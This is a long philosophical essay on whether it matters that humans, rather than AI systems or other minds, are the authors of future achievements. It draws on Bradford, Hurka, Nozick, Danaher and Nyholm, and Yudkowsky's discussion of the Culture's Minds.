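# Does it matter whether humans are the ones who achieve things? Authorship, achievement and partiality toward one's own species

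## Two questions about who achieves things in the future

Philosophers have written more about which outcomes are good than about whether it matters who brings them about. They have mostly considered the second question in small cases, such as an original painting beside a perfect copy, or a mother choosing between her own child and a stranger's. The question becomes much larger if beings other than humans could one day make the discoveries and run the institutions. People most often discuss artificial intelligence, but greatly altered descendants of present humans, or minds with no connection to humanity, would raise the same question.

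An *achievement* is a result that someone brings about through a difficult process and by their own competence. A climber and a cable-car passenger can stand on the same summit, but only the climber has achieved anything by getting there. How difficult the process must be and what sort of competence it requires are disputed. *Authorship* is the relation between an achievement and the agent or group that properly gets the credit for it. A *successor* is a being or civilization that takes humanity's place as the main author of what happens next.

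Four imagined futures help to pin the question down:

1. Humans achieve.
2. Humans live well while machines do the important work.
3. Greatly changed descendants of humans achieve.
4. Unrelated minds achieve after humans are gone.

Suppose that all four futures contain the same discoveries and works of art, and that the lives in them go equally well. Suppose too that humans died out peacefully in the fourth future, so that killing is not a reason to object to it.

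Assuming that human lives go equally well in both futures could hide a loss. The philosopher William Frankena included "power and experiences of achievement" in his list of things that are good in themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces. If he was right, the humans of the second future may lack one ingredient of a good life. A fair comparison holds fixed everything in those lives except what authorship itself adds to them.

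On an *impartial view*, which counts equal goods equally whoever enjoys or produces them, perhaps none of the four futures is better than another. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, gives all four the same score unless authorship raises somebody's well-being. Someone who still prefers the first future to the fourth might be relying on either of two different ideas. One is that the value of an achievement, such as a discovery or a symphony, depends in part on whose it is. The other is that human beings may, out of loyalty, give extra weight to their own species when they choose between futures.

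A person can answer yes to either of these questions and no to the other. Ana, for example, answers yes to the question about authorship and no to the question about favouring humans. She thinks a proof is worth more when a mind has struggled for it and understood it, but she does not care whether that mind is human. She ranks the second future last, because she thinks its machines neither struggle nor understand, and she ranks the other three equally. Ben gives the opposite answers. He thinks a proof is worth the same whoever finds it, but he cares about human beings roughly as he cares about his family. He ranks the first and second futures equally, since his people flourish in both, and he puts both above the fourth. He cannot rank the third until he decides whether the changed descendants still count as his people.

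### What authorship could affect

Even the question about authorship is less simple than it looks, because "does it matter who did it?" could be about several things.

The question of who achieves things could be about how well the achiever's life goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains well-being as what is good *for* a person, or how well that person's life is going for them. Someone who would have to endure several uncomfortable years to accomplish something significant can sensibly ask whether the project is worth it for their own well-being. They would hardly ask this about a project someone else would carry out. If achieving things makes a life better, it is presumably the achiever's life.

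Whether something makes the world better is a separate question from whether it is good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* illustrates the difference with two ordinary sentences, "It is good that you came" and "It is good for him to talk to her". A villain's good health is good for the villain, but one might deny that it is a good thing, or even think it a bad one. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, though it isn't good for the painting. So authorship might enrich authors' lives without making the world any better than it would be if other authors had led equally rich lives. Or it might add something to the world that doesn't benefit anybody.

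That second possibility depends on *final value*, the value a thing has for its own sake and not for what it leads to. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which its owner may treasure for itself as well as for cooking. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) set the terms of the modern debate, held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, so exact duplicates must have equal intrinsic value. If final value is the same as intrinsic value in Moore's sense, who made a thing cannot affect its final value, and two identical proofs, one by a human and one by a machine, have the same final value.

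Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that final value can also depend on a thing's relations to other things. People may value an original work of art for its own sake because of its causal link to the artist, which no copy has. Another example is Princess Diana's dress. One could object that people value the dress only as a means of feeling connected to her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may explain how people came to value the dress, but that they still value the dress itself rather than its usefulness. They leave open whether anyone is right to value things this way, so their argument allows for a yes to the authorship question but does not establish one. One of their examples counts against human authorship, since a wilderness may be valuable precisely because humans have never touched it.

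Someone who sides with Moore need not answer no either, because an achievement includes the doing as well as the result. If a different author had found a proof, the proof would be the same, but the finding of it would be a different event. One could hold that the two events differ in value even though the proof is equally valuable in both cases. The dispute would then be about whether any difference between the events, such as the effort or understanding involved, matters.

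Authorship might instead affect only what people have reason to want, and not how valuable the outcome is. A father at a school sports day wants his daughter to win her race, but he does not think the world will be better if she wins than if another girl does. Cases like this are a problem for a popular account of value, on which being valuable just is being something that it is fitting to favour. *Fitting Attitude Analyses of Value and the Partiality Challenge* describes how personal relations can give people reasons to favour a thing without affecting its value, a difficulty that A. C. Ewing was among the first to notice. If that is right, humans could have good reason to hope that humans write the great works of the future, but it would not follow that a future in which others write them is worse.

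Finally, authorship might affect what living people are owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes a parent deciding which of two sons, Bill and Phil, should receive a family heirloom. Tossing a coin would be impartial, but it would wrong Phil, because the parent has already promised him the heirloom several times. This is true even if Bill would take just as good care of it and enjoy it just as much. Choosing between two equally good outcomes can therefore still wrong someone by breaking a promise. Whether anyone has made present humans such a promise about the future, or whether they have some other claim to a part in it, is a separate question.

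### Reasons, partiality and "us"

The father's reason and the parent's promise both refer back to the person who has them, and philosophers have a name for reasons of that sort. An *agent-relative reason* is one that nobody can state in full without mentioning its holder ("because she is *my* daughter"). An *agent-neutral reason* applies to everyone alike. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, you have reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. There are two ways to spell out the principle behind this:

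- For any person *p* and any act *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For any person *p* and any act *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.

On the first principle, your reason is agent-neutral, and you would have just as much reason to phone a stranger whom the call would please equally. On the second, the condition mentions *p*, so your friend's happiness gives you an agent-relative reason that it does not give to people who are not her friends. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, using the terms "objective" and "subjective", and Parfit (1984) introduced the current terms in *Reasons and Persons*.

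Applied to the four futures, the test distinguishes two reasons for preferring a human one. "Because humans would be the authors" does not refer to the speaker, so if it is a reason at all, it is a reason for anyone, including a visitor from another galaxy who has never met a human. "Because *we* would be the authors" is agent-relative, so the visitor can disregard it. People who prefer a human future often do not say which reason they mean, though the two need very different support. The first requires something about human beings that should matter to an outsider, while the second requires only that the speaker's relation to other humans be of a kind that gives reasons.

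*Partiality* is extra weight that someone gives to others because of that sort of relation, and not because of their qualities. Lange (2022) describes it as the special concern people show for themselves and for those with whom they have a special personal relationship. The everyday case is a parent's concern for their children. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a professor with five children sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial between the candidates because she judges them on merit, and impartial between her children because she gives each the same care regardless of merit, but she cares more for her own children than for other people's. On Bernard Gert's analysis, we can't say whether someone is impartial without specifying toward which group and in what respect. A person could be impartial between nations, and between the living and the unborn, and still be partial to humans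 over everything else.

Most of the people in the four futures do not exist yet, but the philosopher Thomas Douglas points out that parents can be partial to a child before it exists. A couple who plan to have a child can save money for that child rather than spend it on others who could use it just as well. It is much less clear whether people can be partial to a whole species in this way, since nobody has a personal relationship with humanity like the one they have with a son or daughter.

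Philosophers disagree about how far such reasons hold up against impartial ones. Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being must aim at the good in general. Nagel accepts this equal importance but asks whether it should dominate practical reasoning, given that each person also has their own life to live. *Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly* quotes Parfit's middle position that when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for ourselves or those close to us, we often have sufficient reason to do either. On such a view, partiality could make a choice permissible without making it obligatory.

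### Persons, humans and the word "speciesism"

"Human" names a biological species. A *person* is a being of any species with self-awareness, reason and a view of its own future. Parfit begins *Reasons and Persons* by saying that, like his cat, he often simply does what he wants to do, and that he is then not using an ability that only persons have. Weighing reasons is such an ability. The cat does not do it, and a newborn baby, though human, cannot do it yet. The minds of the fourth future might all be persons and none of them human. In that case, a preference for humans would be a ground for preferring the first future to the fourth, but a preference for persons would not.

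The word for that preference is *speciesism*, and it began as an accusation. According to Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, the word came to Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist at the Warneford Hospital in Oxford, in the bath one day in 1970. The social movements of the 1960s had opposed discrimination by race, class and sex but had overlooked animals, and Ryder wanted a term that would put discrimination by species on the same footing. He used it in a leaflet of about 400 words, which he passed around Oxford, and again in a 1971 essay that compared species with race as a ground for discrimination. Shapiro (2022), in *Antedating of "Speciesism"*, gives 1975 as the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s date for the word and traces it back to the leaflet, in which Ryder calls speciesism "a selfish emotional argument rather than a reasoned one".

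Peter Singer, then an Australian graduate student, visited Ryder because of the leaflet and later made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He meant that similar interests deserve equal consideration, which doesn't require treating every species the same way. A dog, for example, has no use for a vote.

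Defining speciesism as a prejudice nearly settles the question of whether it is ever justified. Shelly Kagan, who thinks a person can be a speciesist without being prejudiced, defines it more neutrally as the view that the interests of our own species count more than those of other species. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* compares the two definitions and gives a test case. Someone can spare either a human or an animal five identical units of pain, and spares the human because the human is human. Under the neutral definition, both sides can agree that this is speciesism and still argue about whether it is wrong, so that definition is better for asking whether humans may favour humans. Bernard Williams, the best-known philosopher to defend favouring humans, thought it entirely coherent for an ethical concept to appeal to species membership.

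Ryder had laboratory and farm animals in mind, but the word isn't limited to them. In *Speciesism and Painism (2023)* he extends his view to any robots or aliens that can suffer, and holds that a given amount of pain matters as much in a robot as in a human. He also calls every being that can feel pain a person, which is a much wider use of "person" than the one above and would include Parfit's cat.

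### Good by human standards, or made by humans

People who want a "human future" may want a future that humans would call good, judging by what they care about, or one that humans bring about themselves. It is possible to get one without the other. Humans could build a tyranny that almost all of them would hate to live under, and machines could write novels that human readers would love, in a society that those readers would think just.

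The difference comes up in arguments about advanced AI. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* quotes someone referred to as Nate as writing that "it shouldn't matter who does the job", because the job is not to make one person dictator for life or to spread a particular flag across the universe. Someone can be indifferent in this way about who steers and still care a great deal about where things end up. The economist Robin Hanson's complaint is about the standards themselves. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Hanson accuses people who write about the risks of AI of treating AIs as alien and of seeking too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Someone could share the discomfort and still want humans to write the symphonies, or could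 want human values to prevail without minding who writes the symphonies.

The four futures are designed to separate the two descriptions. They contain the same discoveries and works, and lives that go equally well, so they must rank equally by any human standards based only on those things. But humans are plainly the authors in the first future and not in the fourth. Anyone who prefers the first by human standards must suppose that those standards also cover who did the work, or who is there to enjoy it.

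## What makes an achievement someone's own

Ana, who ranked the second future last, thinks the machines in it neither struggle nor understand. Whether this would stop them from achieving anything depends on what an achievement is. The philosopher Gwen Bradford gave one of the fullest answers in her book *Achievement* (2015).

### Difficulty and competence

Bradford (2016), summarising her book's argument in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks difficulty distinguishes achievements from other processes that lead to a product, such as an acorn's growth into an oak. The product need not be valuable. Standing on top of Everest is worth nothing in itself, yet the first ascent was a great achievement. Tying her shoelaces is no achievement for Bradford, but it is for a man with only one arm. Riding in a helicopter to the summit of Everest isn't an achievement, although she adds elsewhere that piloting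 one there certainly would be, because conditions such as the weather make it extremely difficult.

Difficulty alone is not enough. In *Failure*, Bradford imagines Charlie, who has never played golf and swings wildly while facing the wrong way. A bird catches his ball in mid-air and drops it into the hole. On Bradford's view, Charlie achieves nothing because an achiever must *competently cause* the product, which roughly means knowing what one is doing. She rejects the explanation that his method was too unreliable, because luck also helped in the development of penicillin, and the winner of a close race against many skilled runners could easily have lost. The lottery winner in Philosophical Disquisitions' *the intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) also fails the competence condition. Buying the ticket led to the win, against enormous odds, but the buyer's skill played no part.

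People usually try to avoid difficulty, so it is puzzling that difficult things should be good. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that the product, even a cure for cancer, cannot account for all of an achievement's value. Her explanation is a form of *perfectionism*, the theory that a good life consists in exercising certain capacities characteristic of human beings. Perfectionists have usually focused on reason, and Bradford adds the will, by which she means the ability to exert effort. Doing something difficult exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. She also thinks that exercising both together is worth more than exercising each separately. A reviewer of her book explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that a person could not get the same value from one task that took only willpower and another that took only reasoning.

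Bradford accepts the awkward consequence that washing all one's clothes in a basin with a washboard is a valuable achievement. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and she takes such hobbies as good evidence of what people find worth doing for its own sake. She thinks part of the reason not to use the washboard is that people have more valuable achievements to pursue.

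Victoria University of Wellington's *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI* (2026) uses a similar idea to oppose the argument that using AI is the only rational choice because it saves work. It claims that effort has value in itself and that effort is sometimes the only way to get certain things. Only the first claim is like Bradford's. The second treats effort as a means, so it would no longer hold if there were an easier way to get those things.

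### Goals within goals

Thomas Hurka, in his half of *Games and the Good* (with Tasioulas), agrees that difficult activities are good as such, but he explains their value by the structure of a person's goals. He defines achievement as reaching a goal in the world while having a justified belief that one would reach it. He means this as the practical counterpart of knowledge, since a person who achieves something makes the world fit their mind, whereas the mind of a person who knows something fits the world, and in neither case is the fit mere luck.

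Hurka gives a deliberately artificial way of measuring how good an achievement is. Each goal that a person reaches is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal reached as a means to it. Suppose someone reaches a main goal by way of two intermediate goals, and reaches each of those by way of two smaller ones:

- The four smallest goals are worth 1 unit each, which makes 4.
- The two intermediate goals are worth 1 + 2 = 3 units each, which makes 6.
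- The main goal is worth 1 + 6 = 7 units.

The total is 17 units, compared with 7 for seven unconnected goals. If bad luck keeps the person from reaching the main goal, the total falls to 10. Hurka would add more units for variety among the smaller goals, for precision, and for goals that extend over a longer time or more objects. These features also tend to make an activity difficult, because a complicated plan can go wrong in more places and takes more skill to manage.

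Hurka's favourite example is games, which Bernard Suits defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer's goal is trivial, so any value in golf must come from the playing. But Hurka thinks the goal can matter too. If two activities are equally complex and only one of them produces something good, he thinks that one is better in itself as well as more useful. He borrows Parfit's example of a person who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice, whose life goes better if those efforts save the city. For the same reason, Hurka thinks people should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov.

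Bradford and Hurka disagree about discoveries that nobody was aiming for. In Bradford's partly fictional telling, Alexander Graham Bell was trying to make a hearing aid and ended up with the telephone. She counts such inventions as achievements because, unlike Hurka, she does not require a goal. She has since moved somewhat closer to his view by arguing that attaining an end has value beyond that of the effort and skill. Hurka's requirement of a justified belief also seems too strict for research. Someone who begins work on a cure that a hundred others have failed to find is not justified in believing that they will succeed.

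### Having it happen, seeming to do it, and doing it

Both accounts assume that people care about doing things, not just about getting results or feeling successful. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined several machines to test this. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a tank in which a person floats with electrodes attached to their brain. They can have any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, and will believe it is really happening. Nozick expects that most people would refuse to plug in for life, and concludes that something besides experience matters to them.

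That refusal does not show what that something is, because the tank takes away so much at once. The person in it writes no novel, has no real friends and, Nozick adds, makes no real choices. He therefore imagines further machines to make up for what the first one lacks. A "transformation machine" would turn people into any sort of person they want to be. A "result machine" would produce in the world any result that its user would have produced.

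Someone who used both the experience machine and the result machine could have a novel that readers love and memories of spending years writing it, without having written it. If she has still lost something, then people want to do things, as well as wanting the things to happen and wanting to seem to do them. Nozick thinks they do. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about these machines, and suggests that "perhaps" people want to live their own lives in contact with reality, but he does not work out the details.

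The philosopher Richard Kraut (2024) holds that a *sense* of accomplishment makes a life go well, not the accomplishment itself. If so, the woman with the two machines seems to have lost nothing that bears on her well-being. Nozick returned to the subject in 1989 with the example of an artist whose friends and critics only pretend to admire his work. He says few parents would want such a life for their children, however pleasant it felt. This is a good reason to doubt that only feelings matter, but it does little to show that doing matters, because the artist really did make his art and lacks only sincere admiration. Only the example of the result machine tests whether doing matters in itself, and people's reactions to it are probably less firm than their reactions to the tank.

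### One cure, found in three ways

Suppose Clara, a medical researcher, finds a cure for a disease after twelve years of work. In a second version, her colleague Daniel asks an AI system for a cure and it returns one an hour later. In a third version, the system finds the cure without being asked. The cure is the same in all three versions and helps the same patients.

| | Clara, after twelve years | Daniel, who typed a request | A machine that nobody asked |
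|---|---|---|---|
| Bradford | An achievement | A success, but not an achievement | An achievement of the machine's, if it has a will and understands its work |
| Hurka | A good goal with many others beneath it | A good goal with almost nothing beneath it | An achievement of the machine's, if it has goals and justified beliefs |
| Nozick | She did it | He got what he wanted without doing it | The cure exists, and no human did or seemed to do anything |

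Bradford calls attaining any end a "success", whether or not it was difficult. Easy successes, such as peeling a banana or answering the telephone, are not achievements. Daniel's request is also an easy success, and so not an achievement, even though its result is far more important. By Hurka's arithmetic, Daniel gets a unit or so for reaching his goal, and something extra because the goal was good. But Hurka might not call this an achievement, since he also says that reaching a goal is an achievement when the goal is hard to bring about.

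In one respect Daniel fits Hurka's definition better than Clara does. If the system has a good record, he can justifiably believe that his request will work, while Clara could have had no such confidence when she started. Hurka could reply that she only needed good reason to expect each step to work. That would bring his view closer to Bradford's idea of competence.

Most real cases lie somewhere between Clara and Daniel. Suppose finding the cure takes the seven goals in Hurka's example, and Clara hands the four smallest to a machine. If she gets credit only for the goals she reaches herself, her total falls from 17 units to 5 (3 for the main goal and 1 for each of the two intermediate ones). If she hands over everything except the main goal, she gets only 1. But perhaps goals reached by delegating should count too, since heads of laboratories delegate all the time. In that case Daniel gets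 all 17, which is hard to believe. So the model needs a rule for which goals count as a person's own, and a natural one is that delegated work counts to the extent that the person planned and understood it.

The machine deserves as much credit for its work, if any, in Daniel's case as it would if nobody had asked. A patron who commissions a painting does not become the painter. The machine's engineers have a claim too, because building the system was difficult and took great competence. On Bradford's account, they need not have been aiming at this cure, but they must have competently caused it, and they may have had no idea how the system would find one.

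### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, turn cases like Daniel's into a general worry about work. Their argument has four steps:

1. Achieving things is an important part of what makes work meaningful.
2. How much someone has achieved depends on the value of the output, on whether they made a significant and non-lucky contribution to it, on what their commitment cost them, and on how voluntary it was.
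3. Automation tends to reduce the first three of these for human workers.
4. Automation can therefore leave a workplace producing as much as ever while the people in it achieve less.

The first step draws on Susan Wolf's view that a meaningful life needs activities that a person is passionate about and that others can recognise as valuable. The second combines Bradford's account with work on praise by Hannah Maslen, Julian Savulescu and Carin Hunt. Its conditions can be met to different degrees, and no single one is decisive. An amateur who finishes a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, and an opera that came easily to Mozart may be as great an achievement as one that a lesser composer laboured over. Danaher and Nyholm also deny that someone can earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder.

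Most of the argument is about the third step. If a machine replaces a worker completely, the worker loses whatever that job let them achieve. If people work alongside machines, what they can still achieve depends on how they divide the work. Engineers may design a car that robots build, mechanics may maintain the robots, or workers may build a car that an algorithm designed. Danaher and Nyholm compare the mechanics to a touring musician's road crew, who are necessary to the show but do not perform. Workers who build to an algorithm's design lose the creative part of the work, like a warehouse worker who collects orders along a route that software chose.

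The engineers who supervise the robots seem to lose least, but they may still lose something. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, developed strategies that surprised its designers. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the designers supervised the program but were not responsible for its particular winning moves. The same applies to Daniel and his cure. The cure could hardly be more valuable and he acted freely, but his commitment required no sacrifice and his contribution was slight.

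One objection is that tools have always saved labour without making achievement impossible, and that people often have to put in effort elsewhere instead. An Uber driver no longer has to find customers or plan routes but may work longer hours to earn a living. Danaher and Nyholm answer that longer hours at lower pay are not the kind of burden that makes an achievement greater. That seems right about the driver, but it doesn't cover cases in which people put the effort they save into something better.

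Lucas Scripter (2024) concentrates on those cases in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, and distinguishes the weak claim that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement from the strong claim that it will leave fewer overall. Scripter accepts the weak claim. A doctor who relies on an AI system to diagnose cancer loses the chance to exercise a skill that took years to learn. But the same system may let less specialised doctors in remote places save patients they would otherwise have lost. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". In an "achievement swap", automation frees people for other difficult work. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over very difficult calculations and left economists more time for the conceptual side of modelling. Scripter doubts that the warehouse worker's choice of route past the shelves was ever much of an achievement,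 and thinks the worker's real loss is autonomy.

Scripter raises a problem for achievement spread with the case of a healer who can cure any illness by touch, with no effort and no idea how it works. She saves countless people, but it is hard to call any of her cures an achievement. If a company then gave everyone the same power, many more people would be cured without any increase in achievement. Scripter answers that diagnosis is only one part of medicine, and that the rest will stay difficult, at least in the near and middle term. This answer is sound if machines take over only some of the work. In the second future, where machines do all the important work, doctors have none left to move to and are in much the same position as the healer.

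Another reply is that Danaher and Nyholm focus too much on individuals, when teams have produced many of the greatest human achievements. Perhaps people who work with machines can share in what the whole team achieves. Danaher and Nyholm consider this reply, but find it unconvincing unless people's tasks feel essential, as a necessary part of a set of causes that together produce the result. Being a necessary part of such a set is not enough, though. Daniel's request was one, since the machine would not otherwise have looked for the cure, and so was the purchase of the winning lottery ticket. To share the credit, a team member must presumably also contribute some skill or effort.

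### Good for the achiever and good for the world

Even if Danaher and Nyholm are right that people lose something of value when machines take over their work, it takes several more steps of argument to conclude that the world is better when humans achieve things.

*The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) starts from the claim that achievements make the achiever's life go better, whatever their products are worth. If the world is also better when someone's life goes better, other things being equal, then Clara's discovery improves the world both by helping her patients and by improving her own life. Suppose that the cure is worth 1,000 units to the patients and that finding it is worth 10 to Clara. Her discovery then adds 1,010 units to the world, while the same discovery by a machine that gains nothing from it adds 1,000.

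This is a reason to prefer that Clara rather than the machine finds the cure, but it doesn't depend on her being human. If an alien researcher gained as much from finding the cure as Clara did, the total would again be 1,010. To favour Clara over the alien, we would have to add that aliens cannot gain from achieving things or that gains to humans count for more. Nobody has given a reason to believe the first, and the second is the partiality that the argument was meant to avoid. The extra 10 units are also easy to outweigh. If the machine found the cure a year earlier and this was worth another 50 units to patients, its discovery would be better for the world than Clara's. Bradford would not object, since she says that obligations to others often give people stronger reasons than achievement does.

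The comparison of the four futures makes the argument even weaker. The lives in all four go equally well, and anything that achieving adds to the achievers' lives is already counted in how well they go. Authorship could make a further difference only if an achievement made the world better in some way that benefited nobody.

It is easy to confuse what is good for a person with what makes the world better. The review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accuses him of moving from the second to the first in a discussion of people who feel nothing for others. Hurka argues that their coldness makes the world worse and, because the defect lies in their lives, also makes their lives worse for them. The reviewer accepts that such coldness may be bad, but not that it must be bad *for the cold person*. An argument that moves from a good human life to a better world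 needs just as much justification.

### Agents that are not human

Bradford calls will and reason "characteristically human capacities", but whether this reserves valuable achievement for humans depends on why the capacities matter. If exercising them is good because of what they are, it is good in any being that has them. If it is good because it fulfils human nature, then a being of another kind would flourish by fulfilling its own nature, which might also include will and reason. A perfectionist could insist that only human nature counts, but Bradford's explanation of why climbing Everest is valuable doesn't depend on that claim. Hurka's conditions for achievement are goals, beliefs and a suitable relation between them, and none of these is about species.

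Machines are a harder case than aliens, because it is unclear whether anything is difficult for a machine. Bradford measures difficulty by effort. An AI system may carry out an enormous number of calculations to find a cure, but that much computing is not obviously an exertion of will. If machines exert no effort, nothing they do is an achievement on her account, however impressive.

But human experts raise a problem for the same measure. The reviewer of Bradford's book mentions a violin virtuoso who plays a nearly impossible piece. If long practice has made it easy for her, then by Bradford's test her performance seems no longer difficult, and so not an achievement. One reply is to count the years of practice as part of the process. Another is to call a task difficult if most players would find it so, even if this one doesn't. That would make the virtuoso's performance an achievement again,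 but finding a cure is difficult by the same standard, so a machine that found one without effort would also have achieved something. Anyone who wants to credit the virtuoso and not the machine would do best to appeal to her practice, and would then have to explain why a machine's training is different.

The explanation might be that the machine is not conscious, meaning it has no experiences. Some conditions for achievement do seem to require consciousness. Danaher and Nyholm report that Maslen and her colleagues define effort as a capacity to overcome aversive experiences. A system without experiences has none to overcome, so by that definition it cannot exert effort. It also seems that such a system cannot sacrifice anything for its training. A professional runner gives something up when she spends hours away from her family, because she would have liked to spend them at home. When a machine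 is trained, the company that pays for the electricity bears the cost.

Competence is less clearly tied to consciousness. Bradford points out that people rarely have their ends consciously in mind. In her example, people wake up with the end of getting out of bed and taking a shower, but they don't tell themselves so. An agent can therefore act competently without thinking about what it is doing. But the people in her example are conscious and could state their ends if asked, so the example doesn't show that something that has never been conscious can have ends. Hurka's account raises the same question, because he requires beliefs and goals but says nothing about how they feel. An unconscious machine could earn all 17 of his units if having a goal only means being in a state that steers behaviour toward a result, but none if having a goal requires a conscious mind.

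Even if an unconscious machine can achieve things, its achievements might have no value beyond their products. Kraut sees no value in virtue without conscious thoughts, feelings or desires, and he thinks the same of accomplishment. Nozick's tank does not refute him, because it shows at most that experience isn't enough for a good life, not that a life could be good without any experience. One can consistently hold that an achievement is valuable only if the achiever both brings about the result and experiences the work. On this view Clara's discovery has a value that Daniel's lacks, and a conscious alien's discovery could have that value too. Whether the fourth future contained valuable achievements would then depend on whether its minds were conscious, even though the discoveries were the same.

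## Human purpose beside more capable minds

In the second of the four futures, humans live well while machines do the important work. Iain M. Banks described such a society, the Culture, in a series of science-fiction novels. Its people are beautiful and healthy, have glands in their brains that release drugs on command, and generally live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and large settlements. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that something is badly wrong with this life, despite its comfort.

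### The lion in the story

Some of his complaints are about how easy life in the Culture is. Its people play extremely complicated games, but nothing lasting depends on who wins. If they want something, they ask a Mind how to get it, and the Mind provides it instead of telling them to work it out. They don't seem to get any cleverer as they age.

Yudkowsky's main complaint, though, is that the Minds are there at all, and he explains it with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help to defeat the White Witch, who has imposed an endless winter on Narnia, but Aslan, a talking lion, is really the one who defeats her. He had mustered the armies before the children arrived and could have led them without the children. "Let's face it, the kids are just along for the ride," Yudkowsky writes. He thinks the plot would make more sense without the lion.

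This is a little unfair to the children, since one of them commands the army for part of the battle and another breaks the Witch's wand. But with Aslan there, they don't need to take part, and the humans of the Culture are in the same position. Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless". Its people justify their easy lives by helping less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do this work better and faster, so it can't justify the humans' lives. Rescuing people also can't give life a lasting purpose, because the job is finished once nobody needs rescuing. He concludes that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed".

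He offers two remedies. One is to keep superintelligences off the humans' "playing field". The other is to give human-level minds a different emotional makeup, so that living beside something greater doesn't bother them. He suggests the second only for people who don't exist yet.

Yudkowsky opposes creating sentient superintelligences now, because nobody could undo it and it would take away a role that the people alive today might have wanted to keep. He refuses to do this to them on his own authority. He expected readers to take him for an enemy of progress, and he spends much of the essay denying it. He doesn't want to cap intelligence or keep all superior minds confined. He wants humans to grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life, and then to decide what sort of galaxy to create. Until then, he accepts a superintelligent machine, provided it has no experiences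 and is not a person.

A machine without experiences might not solve the problem he describes. If it can find every cure, humans are as unnecessary as they would be beside a Mind. Humans might still be the main characters, since a tool is not a character, but that would not make anyone need them. So people who want to be needed would also have to want the machine to do less than it could.

### Wanting to do it ourselves

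Yudkowsky argues from the premise that there is "nothing except our own preferences, out of which to construct the Future". He therefore asks readers to suppose they already had health, long lives and the promise of further growth. Would they want new superintelligences near them, or would they prefer humans to remain the main characters? He considers the answer highly informative, though not conclusive.

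The premise could mean only that whoever shapes the future will act on their own preferences, which is hard to deny. Or it could mean that satisfying those preferences is what makes a future good. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. A judge has to rely on her own judgement, but her belief that a defendant is guilty doesn't make him guilty. People who prefer to remain the main characters may likewise be wrong about which future is better.

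Even if preferences make a future good, we still have to decide whose preferences count. Minds that nobody has created don't want anything yet, but they would if they existed. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who says he is too concerned about "six billion squishy things" when space and time are so vast. He answers that he wants the future to show concern for living beings, so it should begin with those alive now. That is a good reason not to push present people aside, but a weaker reason to keep humans in the leading role forever. Yudkowsky himself says only that people might prefer to keep it "for now".

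Still, one part of his argument survives whichever way we read the premise. People can have wishes about who does something, as well as about what gets done. Compare two wishes:

- that someone finds a cure for the disease;
- that *we* find a cure for the disease.

Someone may want a disease to be cured and also want humans to find the cure. A machine that finds the cure can satisfy only the first wish, just as a parent can't give a child what she wants by tying her shoelaces when she wants to tie them herself. So a future that others make for humans could contain everything else humans want and still be a failure by human standards.

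The second wish refers to the people who have it, much as an agent-relative reason refers to its holder. But it can matter to outsiders too. A visitor from another galaxy may not care who cures human diseases, but if she wants humans to get what they want, she has some reason to let them find the cure themselves. The strength of that reason depends on what would be lost by waiting. The patients have wishes too, and most would presumably rather have the cure this year than wait for a human to find it.

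### Would Minds be any worse than gifted humans?

The word "we" in that wish is a problem for Yudkowsky. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* points out that among six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind immediately. That person would make everyone else's efforts superfluous, just as an artificial Mind would. The commenter thinks it odd to tell her that she isn't allowed to become that intelligent because the rest aren't ready.

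Her discoveries satisfy the wish that humanity should do the important work, if she still counts as one of us. But for people who want their own efforts to matter, she is no better than Aslan. Still, most people have always lived alongside others far more gifted, and few concluded that their own lives were pointless. Yudkowsky's phrase "main characters" fits humanity better than individuals, because most humans were never main characters in the story of intelligent life.

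Another commenter thinks that the humans of the Culture need the Minds for protection. Ambitious people have destroyed many civilizations by seeking glory in war, and perhaps only something much stronger than humans can stop them. Yudkowsky could give this job to his machine, which has no experiences, so the objection shows at most that humans need a powerful guardian, not that the guardian must be a person.

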